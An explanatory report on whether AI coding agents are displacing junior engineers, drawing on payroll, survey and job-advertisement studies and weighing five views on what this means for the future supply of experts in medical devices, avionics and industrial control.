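# Whether AI tools are displacing junior engineers, and what that means for expertise in regulated fields

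## Junior engineers, domain experts and regulated fields

Companies give junior engineers, who are in their first years of the occupation, the smaller and better-defined parts of engineering work, and over some years many of those who stay learn to do the rest. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, employers in software and other office work have cut back on hiring beginners, while AI tools have gone from answering questions about code to carrying out whole programming assignments. Many people connect the two and worry that an industry that stops hiring beginners will eventually run short of experts. A shortage would matter a good deal in medical devices, avionics (the electronics and software aboard aircraft) and industrial control, where an engineer's mistake can kill someone.

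Public debate often conflates three questions, which are whether employers are hiring fewer junior engineers, whether AI is the reason, and whether there will be too few experts later. Evidence that hiring fell does not answer the other two. Suppose a maker of infusion pumps, which meter drugs into a patient's vein, hired six graduate engineers a year up to 2022 and only one in 2026. Its payroll records would show the drop but not the cause. AI may now write the test scripts that graduates used to write. But the firm may instead have shelved a product because borrowing became expensive, hired too many people in 2021, or found beginners hard to train over video after its senior engineers moved to working from home. Whether there is a shortage of pump experts in 2036 depends on whether the graduates it turned away found engineering work elsewhere, how fast the one it hired learns, how many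 seniors retire, and whether the firm starts hiring again in 2028.

Research on real payrolls has the same difficulty. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in other jobs, but they do not attribute the gap to AI. Even if AI did cause it, the effect on expertise could be temporary. In a theoretical model from *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026), AI that makes workers more productive leads firms to freeze junior hiring. The freeze later causes a shortage of senior workers, which sets off a surge of junior hiring. Those who entered the job market during the freeze, called a "lost cohort" in the model, still lose out.

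### What a junior post is for

On a typical software team, junior engineers fix small bugs, add minor features and write tests. A more experienced colleague reviews each change before it is merged, and these review comments are a large part of the junior engineers' training.

A junior engineer at a medical device or avionics firm writes less new code than one in an unregulated field and spends more time gathering evidence that the product meets its requirements. A typical early assignment starts from a written requirement, such as that a pump must sound an alarm within a set time after the line blocks. The junior writes a test procedure for it, runs the procedure on a bench with real hardware, and records the result along with the software version and the instruments used. The junior then adds an entry to the traceability table, which links every requirement to the code that implements it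 and the test that checks it. When a test fails, the junior often has to find out whether the fault lies in the product, the test or the bench. Much of this work is dull, but it teaches people how a pump can fail.

A junior post therefore yields two things: output now and a trained person later. Friebel and colleagues build their model on this dual purpose. Juniors in it learn only by doing tasks, and next year's seniors are this year's seniors who stay, plus the juniors who have learned enough and stay:

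next year's seniors = (1 − *a*) × seniors + (1 − *b*) × *q* × juniors

Here *a* and *b* are the shares of seniors and juniors who leave each year, and *q* is a junior's chance of qualifying as a senior within the year. In a made-up example, a firm has 100 seniors and loses 5% of them a year, and each junior has a 10% chance of leaving and a 20% chance of qualifying. The firm needs about 28 juniors to keep the number of seniors constant, since 28 × 0.9 × 0.2 is about 5. With no juniors and no seniors hired from outside, it has 95 seniors after one year and 77 after five. The firm saves on salaries immediately but loses seniors gradually, so employment data from the first few years of a hiring freeze can be a poor guide to the eventual supply of experts.

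In the model, *q* is proportional to the work juniors get. If the firm keeps all 28 juniors but gives half of their tasks to an AI system, it produces half as many new seniors, and its headcount doesn't show the problem.

Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services, which sells AI coding tools, called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard", arguing that ten years later nobody would have learned anything. A firm can hire seniors trained elsewhere, but Friebel and colleagues find that this fails when much of what seniors know is specific to their own firm, as knowledge of one company's pumps may well be. Such a firm loses value when its supply of juniors dries up.

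### Codified and tacit knowledge

Domain experts have years of experience with one field, its products and the ways they fail. Some of what sets them apart from a good graduate isn't in any textbook. Economists distinguish codified knowledge, which people have written down in textbooks, standards and procedures, from tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people learn by practicing alongside experienced colleagues.

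Industrial control has examples of both kinds of knowledge. Many sensors in a plant report their readings as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps, where 4 is the bottom of the measuring range and 20 is the top. A current near zero usually means a broken wire or a dead sensor. Any handbook explains this, and a student can learn it in an afternoon. An engineer who has worked around storage tanks for years might notice that one tank's level reading has not wavered for an hour and suspect a stuck sensor, because liquid in a working tank rarely sits that still. How steady a reading must be to suggest a fault varies from tank to tank, and the engineer may not be able to give a rule. If someone works out a rule and puts it in a procedure, that know-how becomes codified, so the line between the two kinds moves over time.

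Language models and new graduates both get their knowledge largely from text. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why AI might affect beginners first, since it substitutes for codified knowledge and makes tacit knowledge more useful. To look for signs of this, they scored each occupation's reliance on codified knowledge mostly by the schooling it requires, and on tacit knowledge mostly by the experience and on-the-job training it requires. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely more on tacit knowledge. Only the result for experienced workers held up when they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation. Because their codified score mostly measures schooling, this leaves the explanation for beginners plausible but weakly supported.

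### Scoring occupations for AI exposure

Most studies in this area compare occupations that are more and less "exposed" to AI. Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, and it contains no information on whether anyone there uses AI. The most widely used scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from O*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks, and had both human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 model sort the tasks under three labels:

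- E0, no exposure: a language model would not cut the time for the task by half at equal quality.
- E1, direct exposure: a person using something like ChatGPT could do the task in half the time or less, with no loss of quality.
- E2, exposure through added software: the model alone would not halve the time, but tools built on top of it could.

The usual summary score, β, counts an E1 task as one and an E2 task as a half. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which three are E1, four E2 and three E0, scores (3 + 2) ÷ 10, or 0.5. Counting only the E1 tasks would give 0.3, and counting E2 tasks in full would give 0.7, so an occupation's exposure depends a good deal on how readily companies build the extra software. Based on human ratings, the average occupation scored about 0.3 on β. Occupations that require programming scored high.

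These scores have known weaknesses, some of which bear directly on engineering. The raters knew language models well, but most did not work in the occupations they were judging. People and GPT-4 chose the same label only about two-thirds of the time, and both tended to have trouble labeling tasks where a regulation or norm calls for human oversight. Eloundou and colleagues warn that a list of tasks may leave out tacit skills that competent work requires.

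The scores also date from 2023. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Exposure Scores* that when other researchers applied the same rating rules with three newer models, average exposure differed 3.6-fold depending on which model did the rating. The models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix thinking with physical work, as testing a device on a bench does. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) offers a newer measure, based on how well a task suits reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Its scores correlate with β at about 0.92 across all tasks, but at only 0.38 to 0.43 when physical tasks are excluded. Part of that fall comes from the change in the set of tasks, but it also suggests that the measures agree largely because they all separate desk work from manual work. They are much less reliable for ranking one kind of engineer against another.

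Exposure scores also do not distinguish between automating a task and helping a person do it. One engineer gives an AI tool a requirement and gets back a finished test script, while another writes the script and asks the tool which cases it misses. Both uses count as exposure because they save time, although only the first engineer has stopped writing test scripts.

To separate automation from assistance, researchers look at how people use the tools. Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, sorts Claude conversations into those that automate a task and those that assist a person with it; coding accounts for most of the most common tasks. The sorting is imperfect because, as Anthropic notes in a caveat quoted by the trade publication HR Dive, a user may ask for a complete memo, which looks like automation, and then rewrite it. Still, the distinction seems to matter, because Brynjolfsson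 and colleagues find the decline among young workers concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate. Even when AI assists engineers, their jobs aren't guaranteed. If each engineer gets through twice as much work and customers want no more of it, the firm needs fewer engineers, though it may need more if cheaper engineering brings in new orders.

### What coding agents can do in late 2026

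In 2023, chatbots wrote code that a person had to paste in, run and debug. Coding agents in 2026 open the project's files, edit them, run the tests, read the error messages and try again, often for hours.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task it completes successfully half the time. Task length is how long skilled people take, and most of the tasks involve software. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate has an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. By May 2026, METR was warning in the notes to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR has since added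 much longer tasks, and time horizons have continued to grow rapidly.

METR compares its tasks to work that a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project, and the people it times have about five years of experience on average. A twelve-hour horizon is therefore measured against skilled people who lack context, and it does not mean that an agent can replace an experienced engineer for twelve hours. Most newcomers to a device firm also lack context, but beginners are usually less skilled than the people METR times.

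Agents still perform unevenly across tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they do best where a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics, and are weaker where success takes judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful. OpenAI's figures for its own research staff also vary by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an estimated unaided success rate of 46% in October on assignments that would take a person two to four hours, double the rate in March. By type of work, the estimate ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

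### What makes a field regulated

In a regulated field, a company must satisfy binding safety rules, and often win an authority's approval, before it can sell or operate what it has built. The rules differ between fields, but they generally require competent people to do the work and documents to prove that they did it properly. Bridges and drugs fall under such rules too, but medical devices, avionics and industrial control are better test cases here because their safety now depends so heavily on software, which coding agents can help write.

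Regulated fields also combine work that agents do well with work they do badly. Firms in these fields write detailed requirements for a product, then verify by test, review, analysis or proof that the product meets them. Much of that work has a checkable answer, but verification cannot establish that the requirements were right. On Boeing's 737 MAX, flight-control software worked as its designers had specified when it pushed the aircraft's nose down on a reading from a single faulty sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Spotting a bad requirement before it reaches an aircraft takes someone who knows how sensors fail in service, and engineers have commonly started to learn that as juniors, by writing tests and tracing failures.

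## The main views and the points on which they part

If firms stop giving that work to juniors, they may eventually run short of people who can spot a bad requirement. How much to worry depends on why junior hiring fell, whether it will recover, and how much experience will be worth by then. Most writers on the subject hold one of five views, or a mixture of two. Several work for companies that sell AI tools, and one of the organizations represented trains programmers, so they have a stake in the answer.

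### AI is removing the first rung of the ladder

Beginners do the simple, well-specified part of a job. The argument is that AI now does much of this work more cheaply, so firms hire fewer beginners. Since every expert was once a beginner, there will be fewer experts in ten or twenty years.

Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) work out the middle steps in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. "Seniority-biased" means that new technology lowers demand for junior workers relative to senior ones. In their account, AI changes demand for juniors in three ways. At the infusion-pump maker, for example, an agent writes the test scripts, so juniors lose that task. Other tasks go faster, so one junior does the bench work of two. Juniors can also take on some work that used to need a senior, such as tracing a fault through unfamiliar code. Only this last change raises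 demand for juniors. The first two reduce it if the firm needs its tasks in fairly fixed proportions, as when a pump needs 400 tests however cheap testing becomes.

Hosseini and Lichtinger find that tasks AI can do are disappearing from junior job advertisements at firms that adopted it, with little sign that seniors' tasks are replacing them. Junior employment at those firms fell about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters. They concede that the fall began so soon after ChatGPT's release that firms may have been cutting back in anticipation of what AI would do. If those firms expected too much, the decline "may ultimately prove temporary", a possibility that weakens the forecast of a lasting shortage.

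In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano argues that having fewer beginners will lead to fewer experts. Firms have accepted the cost of training beginners because the routine work they did while learning covered it. Without that work, an employer has little reason to pay to train people whom a rival can then hire away. Garicano also describes a "supervision threshold". People below it compete with AI because it can do their work with little oversight, while people above it can tell when its output is wrong and so can use it to do far more. Graduates used to cross the threshold by doing routine work for a few years, and Garicano worries that this route is closing.

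Amazon's Matt Garman only partly belongs in this group. In December, Fortune (2025) reported his view that a company with no junior staff coming up eventually "explodes on itself". But he is warning employers against cutting off junior hiring, not predicting that they will all do it. He thinks juniors are worth hiring because they cost the least and know AI tools well, which puts him close to the people who expect hiring to recover.

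People who hold this view often cite the payroll study of young workers. However, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call its results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates of the effect of AI" and do not know whether the employment gap will keep widening.

### Hiring is weak for other reasons

Two economists at Google, Iscenko and Curto Millet, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that AI is not to blame for the decline in young workers' employment, mainly because of the timing. US job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in the spring of 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out, as the Federal Reserve began its sharpest run of interest-rate rises in four decades. These occupations cluster in industries sensitive to borrowing costs, such as information and finance. Nearly half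 of the decline among young software and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023, when large companies had hardly had time to rebuild their operations around a chatbot.

A hiring freeze at every level would show up mainly among the young. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at each age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or dismissals would shrink the group aged 22 to 25 by a quarter, because its oldest members would move into the next group and no new 22-year-olds would join. The older groups would stay the same size, because younger colleagues would age into them. Someone who looked only at the totals by age might conclude that employers had singled out beginners.

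Iscenko and Curto Millet think the cause matters because the wrong diagnosis will produce "overly narrow and inappropriate remedies". A government that blamed AI might, for instance, pay to retrain graduates for jobs that AI can't do, when the problem is that employers aren't hiring.

Remote work is another possible explanation besides interest rates. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examine remote work and AI together as influences on early-career hiring.

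This view is more persuasive about 2022 and 2023 than about what came later. Iscenko and Curto Millet were responding to the first version of the payroll study, from August 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since found the gap still widening in mid-2026, well after interest rates peaked, which would not be expected if interest rates were the only cause. The two Google economists limit their reassurance to events so far and want governments and researchers to keep watching. Their employer sells AI, but their argument rests on job-advertisement data that other economists can check.

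### The dip is temporary

People who expect hiring to recover usually accept that AI caused at least part of the fall. They argue that once a freeze has left a firm short of seniors, it can't easily hire more, because other firms have made the same cut. Juniors then become worth training again, and new ones learn faster with AI's help.

The model from Friebel and colleagues predicts a recovery of this kind if AI only makes workers more productive, with the ratio of juniors to seniors eventually returning to where it started. The ratio changes permanently only if AI speeds up learning, in which case it falls. If each junior's chance of qualifying in the earlier example doubled to 40%, the firm would need 14 juniors instead of 28.

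Faster learning by newcomers would protect the supply of experts, but it would also make entry-level hiring less likely to return to its old level, because producing each expert would take fewer entry-level jobs. A graduate looking for work and a hospital that depends on pump experts could reasonably feel differently about that.

Some practitioners think juniors are already a bargain. Willison (2026) quotes findings from a retreat on the future of software engineering held by the consultancy Thoughtworks, including the claim that "Juniors are more profitable than they have ever been". On this view, AI tools shorten the early months in which beginners take up more of their colleagues' time than they save. Participants were more worried about mid-level engineers who joined during the long hiring boom and may never have learned the fundamentals.

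In the same findings, juniors are described as "a call option on future productivity". A call option is a contract in which the buyer pays a small sum now, called the premium, for the right to buy something later at a fixed price. The programmer Kent Beck makes the same comparison. In Fuchs's (2026) summary, a junior's salary is the premium a company pays for the senior that junior will become, and the number of tasks the junior completes hardly matters. Unlike the holder of a financial option, though, a firm has no exclusive right to the senior it trains and no price fixed in advance. Any competitor can hire that senior, who will want a senior's pay. This is Garicano's problem again, and the main reason to doubt that firms will start training people in time.

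Others see reasons to expect a recovery in junior hiring that have little to do with a shortage of seniors. Osmani's *The Next Two Years of Software Engineering* treats a collapse and a rebound as equally open possibilities, with the rebound coming "as software spreads into every industry". CodeYourFuture, a non-profit that trains people for tech jobs, considers talk of a "job-pocalypse" exaggerated, according to The Global Recruiter's *Tech "Job-pocalypse" Exaggerated says CodeYourFuture* (2026). *A proposal* (2026), a blog post on hiring, attributes much of the collapse to nobody knowing how to interview for a job AI has changed so much. It suggests a test that gives candidates one AI model to play a customer and another to build with, while employers watch who works out what the customer needs. If the post is right about the cause, some hiring could return as soon as firms have a test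 they trust.

The claim that newcomers will learn faster is the most contested part of this view. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* by academics at Queen's University in Ontario, argues that tools which help novices perform like experts "simultaneously make them less likely to become experts". It says that people acquire judgment by struggling with problems, correcting their own errors and reasoning without certainty, and that AI lets beginners skip this. A beginner who learns the slow way also risks looking worse than a colleague who relies on AI, because many employers promote people on their early output.

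### Experience will lose its value

A shortage of experts would matter less if firms needed fewer of them. AI models can now write code and supply much of what experienced engineers know, such as the quirks of a programming language or the right library for a job. People still have to decide what to build, but some newcomers do that as well as veterans. If models keep improving, they will replace more of what engineers learn from experience, and training fewer junior engineers will do less harm each year.

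Felix Rieseberg, a hiring manager at Anthropic, stopped giving candidates coding interviews in October 2026 because Claude had become better at the exercises than they were. In *Hunger beats tenure*, Rieseberg (2026) describes relatively new engineers who "fly past people who are probably better coders". Rieseberg's explanation is that newcomers notice things established staff have stopped seeing, and can now build a working prototype over a weekend instead of having to lobby for permission. The example given comes from an interview at Notion, which makes note-taking software. Staff there thought the product could never work offline, partly because they believed the chief executive would not allow users to download single pages. Nobody had asked whether this was true, and it turned out not to be.

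Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, takes a more moderate view in *What about juniors?* (2026). He observes that software engineers spend an unusually long apprenticeship shielded from customers and budgets, largely so that they can learn the craft of programming. He argues that this time becomes less valuable as machines take over the craft, so juniors should own a project, meet a deadline and talk to customers much earlier than managers are used to. But he also wants them to learn more of the underlying science, and thinks that weighing a problem's conflicting constraints is still the core of an experienced engineer's job. Juniors would still need an apprenticeship, but a shorter one with different content.

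Danjou makes a still narrower claim, that the engineers at risk are those with five to ten years' experience whose main skill is writing clean code. Staff and principal engineers, who already spent most of their time on design and coordinating teams, gain from AI because it lets them produce more in the little time they spend coding.

These three describe a loss of value in particular kinds of experience. For the stronger claim to hold, that deep knowledge of a field will lose value too, AI would have to acquire what people now learn only by practice, such as the sense that a tank's level reading has been steady for too long. Coding agents have improved so fast that it would be rash to rule this out within a new graduate's working life. But the evidence so far comes from software companies, where the only loss from a bad weekend prototype is the time spent on it.

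Anthropic's own hiring partly supports this view and partly contradicts it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that hiring managers there increasingly stress autonomy and judgment over technical domain expertise. Juniors' share of the company's technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since 2025, according to *A proposal*. Anthropic seems to value specialist knowledge less than it did, but it is hiring proportionally fewer of the people who have yet to acquire it. This may be because judgment also takes years to develop, or because managers can't easily detect it in someone with no track record.

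### Regulated engineering is a special case

One view is that medical devices, avionics and industrial control should be treated separately because dangerous mistakes in them may stay hidden for years, which is why the rules require competent people. Much of what those people know about how a product fails is tacit and specific to that product. On this view, AI gives them more material to check, so demand for them holds up even if ordinary software companies need fewer experts.

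Safety science offers support for the last step. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) draws on cognitive systems engineering, which developed in the early 1980s as computers took over the control of safety-critical systems. The field's central idea is that "introducing new automation changes the nature of the work that humans do", so people end up with different work, some of it new, rather than simply less. Hochstein sees this in the figures from Anthropic. By August 2026, AI agents there were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked, and Wilmers and colleagues identify human attention as the limit on what the agents achieve. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

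The same limit would be tighter at a pump maker. Suppose its agents draft 200 test procedures a day and an expert needs half an hour to review each one carefully. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours, a full day's work for more than twelve people. A company that makes a photo-sharing app could check a sample and fix other problems when users complain, but the pump maker has to be able to show that its tests are sound, so it must either find enough reviewers or slow the agents down.

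A newcomer's perspective is also less reliably helpful in regulated fields. The supposed obstacle at Notion was a belief that nobody had checked. On a pump, a design rule that looks pointless to a newcomer may exist because a patient once died, and only someone who knows the product's history can tell whether the rule has a reason like that behind it. Similarly, the Queen's University academics expect chief clinicians to go on needing deep expertise even if AI takes over routine knowledge work. Hochstein writes about a software company, however, so applying the argument to aircraft and chemical plants relies on what those fields have in common with software, and on their higher stakes.

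A skeptic can reply that rules only delay the decline in junior hiring. Rules generally require evidence and competent people, and an agent can draft evidence as easily as other text. Once regulators accept AI-drafted tests, device makers will have the same reasons as everyone else to hire fewer graduates. Requiring competent reviewers protects the current reviewers' jobs but doesn't help the graduates who would have replaced them. Regulated fields could then stop producing experts even though they would need them for longer than other fields.

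Whether this reply succeeds depends on why regulated fields need experts. If the main reason is the rules, the need will last only until regulators revise them. If the reason is that people with long experience catch dangerous mistakes that AI misses, the need will last as long as that remains true, whatever the rules require.

### What each view predicts

Several of these views can be true at once. Interest rates may explain most of the fall in junior hiring in 2022 and AI most of what followed, and a shortage of experts may be brief in web development and long in avionics. Different views can also lead to the same forecast. If borrowing costs drove the fall, junior hiring should recover as interest rates fall. In the model from Friebel and colleagues, it recovers when senior staff run short. A good year for graduates in 2027 would fit both explanations, so economists would have to check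 whether the recovery followed lower interest rates or a shortage of senior staff.

The table shows what each view implies on the disputed points. Some entries are inferences, since few of the people named above address every point.

| Disputed point | AI removes the first rung | Other causes | Temporary dip | Experience loses value | Regulated fields differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far has junior hiring fallen? | Far, and it will keep falling in exposed jobs | It fell along with senior hiring in a general slowdown | Sharply, but it will rebound | Sharply, though years of experience matter less in who gets hired | Less than in ordinary software, or later |
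| Is AI the cause? | Mostly | Mostly not, so far | At least in part | Yes | Less than elsewhere, so far |
| How do seniors and AI-fluent newcomers compare? | Seniors gain more, because they can catch AI's errors | No clear prediction | Newcomers become useful sooner than they used to | Newcomers match or overtake many seniors | Seniors stay ahead where errors are hard to see |
| Do people who learn with AI become experts? | Fewer do, because they get less practice | No clear prediction | Yes, and faster | Perhaps not, but it matters less | Only if they also practice on real products |
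| Who pays for training? | Too few firms, unless others share the cost | Firms, once the economy improves | Firms, once seniors are scarce | Nobody needs to pay for as much of it | Firms must, or they will lack competent staff |
| Will regulated fields run short of experts? | Yes, as today's seniors retire | Only if the slowdown lasts | For some years, until new hires qualify | Not for long, as AI takes over more expert work | Yes, if firms cut training while the need persists |

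## How far junior hiring has fallen

All five views assume that junior hiring has fallen. The evidence is strong for software and office jobs in the United States and mixed elsewhere. Estimates of the shortfall among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI range from 19% in a large set of US payroll records to about zero in Norway. Much of this variation comes from differences in who counts as junior, which employers the data cover, and what the researchers compare young workers with.

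### Young workers on US payrolls

The 19% comes from the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, which runs payroll for US firms with more than 26 million workers in total. They counted full-time employees under 70 at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them 3.5 to 5 million people a month. They then sorted occupations into five groups by the β exposure score and tracked the headcount of each age group. Software developers, accountants and receptionists are in the most exposed fifth, and plumbers, cleaners and home health aides are in the least exposed.

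Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three. If each side had started with 1,000 young workers, the exposed side would have ended with 890 and the other with 1,100, making the exposed side 19% smaller than if it had kept pace. Of the 210-worker gap, 110 are a drop in headcount and 100 are growth that the exposed side missed. Reading the 19% as the share of jobs lost would considerably overstate the drop, which was about 11%.

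The size of the drop also depends on how the researchers treat missing job titles. ADP has no title for roughly 30% of workers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill many of the gaps with the same worker's title from another month. With the gaps filled, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations is 12% below its November 2022 level. Without that step it is 8% below, so the drop is about a third smaller. Employment in the least exposed jobs grows either way, so the overall pattern holds.

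By contrast, employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%. Young workers in exposed jobs are too few to have much effect on national totals. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in a closely related ADP sample, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed groups. That is about 4% of all workers, so an 11% fall among them lowers total employment by less than half a percent. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample, employment rose about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, and they find no sign of economy-wide job losses from AI.

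The shortfall among young workers widened steadily from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The Stanford lab and ADP now publish monthly updates. ADP Research reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. In July it was 3% lower, the 34th consecutive month of year-on-year decline, ADP's chief economist, Richardson, reports in *Canaries Dashboard*. Young workers' employment in the least exposed jobs was flat over the year in both months. Growth in less exposed jobs accounts for nearly half of the 19% gap, so if that growth has stopped, the gap can widen further only if employment in exposed jobs keeps falling.

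The decline has begun to reach people in their late twenties. In July, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds was down 2.1% from a year earlier in highly exposed jobs and up 1.8% in the least exposed jobs. Some of the decline is probably due to the small intakes of 2023 growing older, since someone who was 24 then is 27 now.

The drop is steeper for software developers. ADP Research reported that employment of the youngest developers in July 2025 was 20% below its late 2022 peak. Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave the same figure in draft slides from January 2026, using data through September 2025. Unlike the 19%, this figure measures only the fall in headcount, with no comparison group. Their August paper charts the series up to June 2026 without stating a number. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, updated in October 2026, still describes "large declines" for developers aged 22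 to 25, with modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older ones.

The fall also varies by region and sex. Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI is down about 21% in the West and 13% in the Northeast, but 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. Young women's employment in this group has shrunk by 4.5% a year since ChatGPT's release and young men's by 2.5%. Women did worse than men in less exposed jobs too, so AI exposure explains only part of that difference.

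### Fewer hires, and no rise in departures

Headcount can shrink because a firm hires fewer people or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count someone as a hire when they appear on a firm's payroll after being absent the month before, and as a separation when they drop off it, whether they resigned or were laid off. To calculate annual rates, the researchers divide the year's total hires and total separations by the headcount at the start of that year.

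Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 at every age, in exposed and less exposed jobs alike. Economists call this a "low hire, low fire" market. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, so layoffs can't account for the employment gap between them. The gap comes from hiring, which has fallen further in exposed jobs since 2022. On average, young developers with jobs are no more likely to leave them than before, but graduates looking for a first job have fewer openings.

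Fewer juniors have started since 2023, so a firm that kept its existing juniors would first run short of engineers with about five years' experience around 2028.

Canada has a similar pattern among workers in general. Researchers at the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had a harder time finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, while the rates at which workers lose or leave jobs have stayed about equal. The gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication.

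Employers have barely adjusted base pay. In the ADP data, starting salaries for young hires show no obvious relationship to AI exposure. People who stayed with the same firm got slightly smaller raises in exposed jobs, but this was true at every age, and the differences are small next to a 20-point gap in employment. For a while, young software developers' base pay grew somewhat faster than their older colleagues'. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have cut back most on their lowest-paid recruits, which would raise average pay even if nobody got a raise. Their figures leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in many highly exposed jobs, so firms may have reduced those without it showing in the data.

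### A national survey finds a much smaller gap

The main reason to doubt the size of the payroll figures is the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey of US households. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Over the same years, the gap in the ADP data was 13.2 points. The survey's margin of error runs from a 5.5-point gap to a 1.1-point advantage for the exposed group, so the data are consistent with no gap but not with one as large as ADP's.

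Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this comparison and looked for reasons. Restricting the survey to full-time employees, as in the ADP sample, changed almost nothing. They learned more by splitting both sources by industry. A negative number in the table means young workers' employment grew less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Industry group | Gap in ADP data, 2022 to 2024 (points) | Gap in American Community Survey (points) |
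|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Goods-producing | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |

The survey figures for single industries have wide margins of error, but they are close to ADP's for professional services, information and finance, where many software developers work. The two sources differ most for schools, hospitals and government. ADP's customers are also more concentrated in the industries with the largest gap. Professional services, information and finance account for 34% of young workers in its sample, compared with 22% in the survey.

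A change in the survey's methods may explain part of the disagreement. The Census Bureau revised how it estimates the population for 2024, mainly to count immigration better, and advised users against comparing totals across years. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents directly, without the Bureau's population weights, the survey's gap grew from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still only about a third of the gap in ADP's data.

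Some juniors may also have moved to employers outside the sample. ADP's customers are larger than average, very few have under ten employees, and the study drops any firm that opened or closed during the period. If big companies stopped taking graduates and small new ones took them on instead, the payroll data would show only the first change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn against applying the size of their estimates to the whole economy. The evidence supports a large fall in professional and information firms and a smaller one, of uncertain size, across all industries.

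The goods-producing row includes makers of medical devices, aircraft and control equipment. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations at goods-producing firms grew by 7.5% between 2022 and 2024, only slightly less than in the least exposed. This is weak evidence about avionics engineers in particular, because the row also includes construction firms and office clerks, it stops in 2024, and some engineers who work on regulated products are on the payroll of software or consulting firms. Still, through 2024 there was no general collapse in young people's office and engineering jobs at companies that make physical things.

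The monthly Current Population Survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate, can't settle the question. It covers about 60,000 households, but only 23 to 48 of the people surveyed in any month are software developers aged 22 to 25, so one developer more or less changes the count by 2% to 4%.

### What employers ask for in job advertisements

Economists use job advertisements to study what firms want from applicants, because payroll records don't contain that information. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) analyzes about 5.7 million US advertisements for software developers. The data come from Lightcast, a company that collects online job postings from more than 50,000 sources. The paper counts an advertisement as junior if it asks for three years' experience or less, and as senior if it asks for four or more.

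Westby and colleagues compared how junior and senior job advertisements changed between the twelve months before ChatGPT's release and the twelve months after. This difference-in-differences design uses the change in senior advertisements to estimate how junior ones would have changed without ChatGPT. Junior vacancies fell about 14% relative to senior ones (−0.151 on a logarithmic scale), and other versions of the calculation give 14% to 15%.

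The 14% fall in junior advertisements is relative to senior ones, so it leaves out any change that affected both, and demand for developers at all levels was cooling in 2023. If senior advertisements had fallen by a hypothetical 40%, junior ones would have fallen by about 48%, since 0.6 × 0.86 is about 0.52. Graduates looking for work in 2023 therefore faced a total fall larger than 14%.

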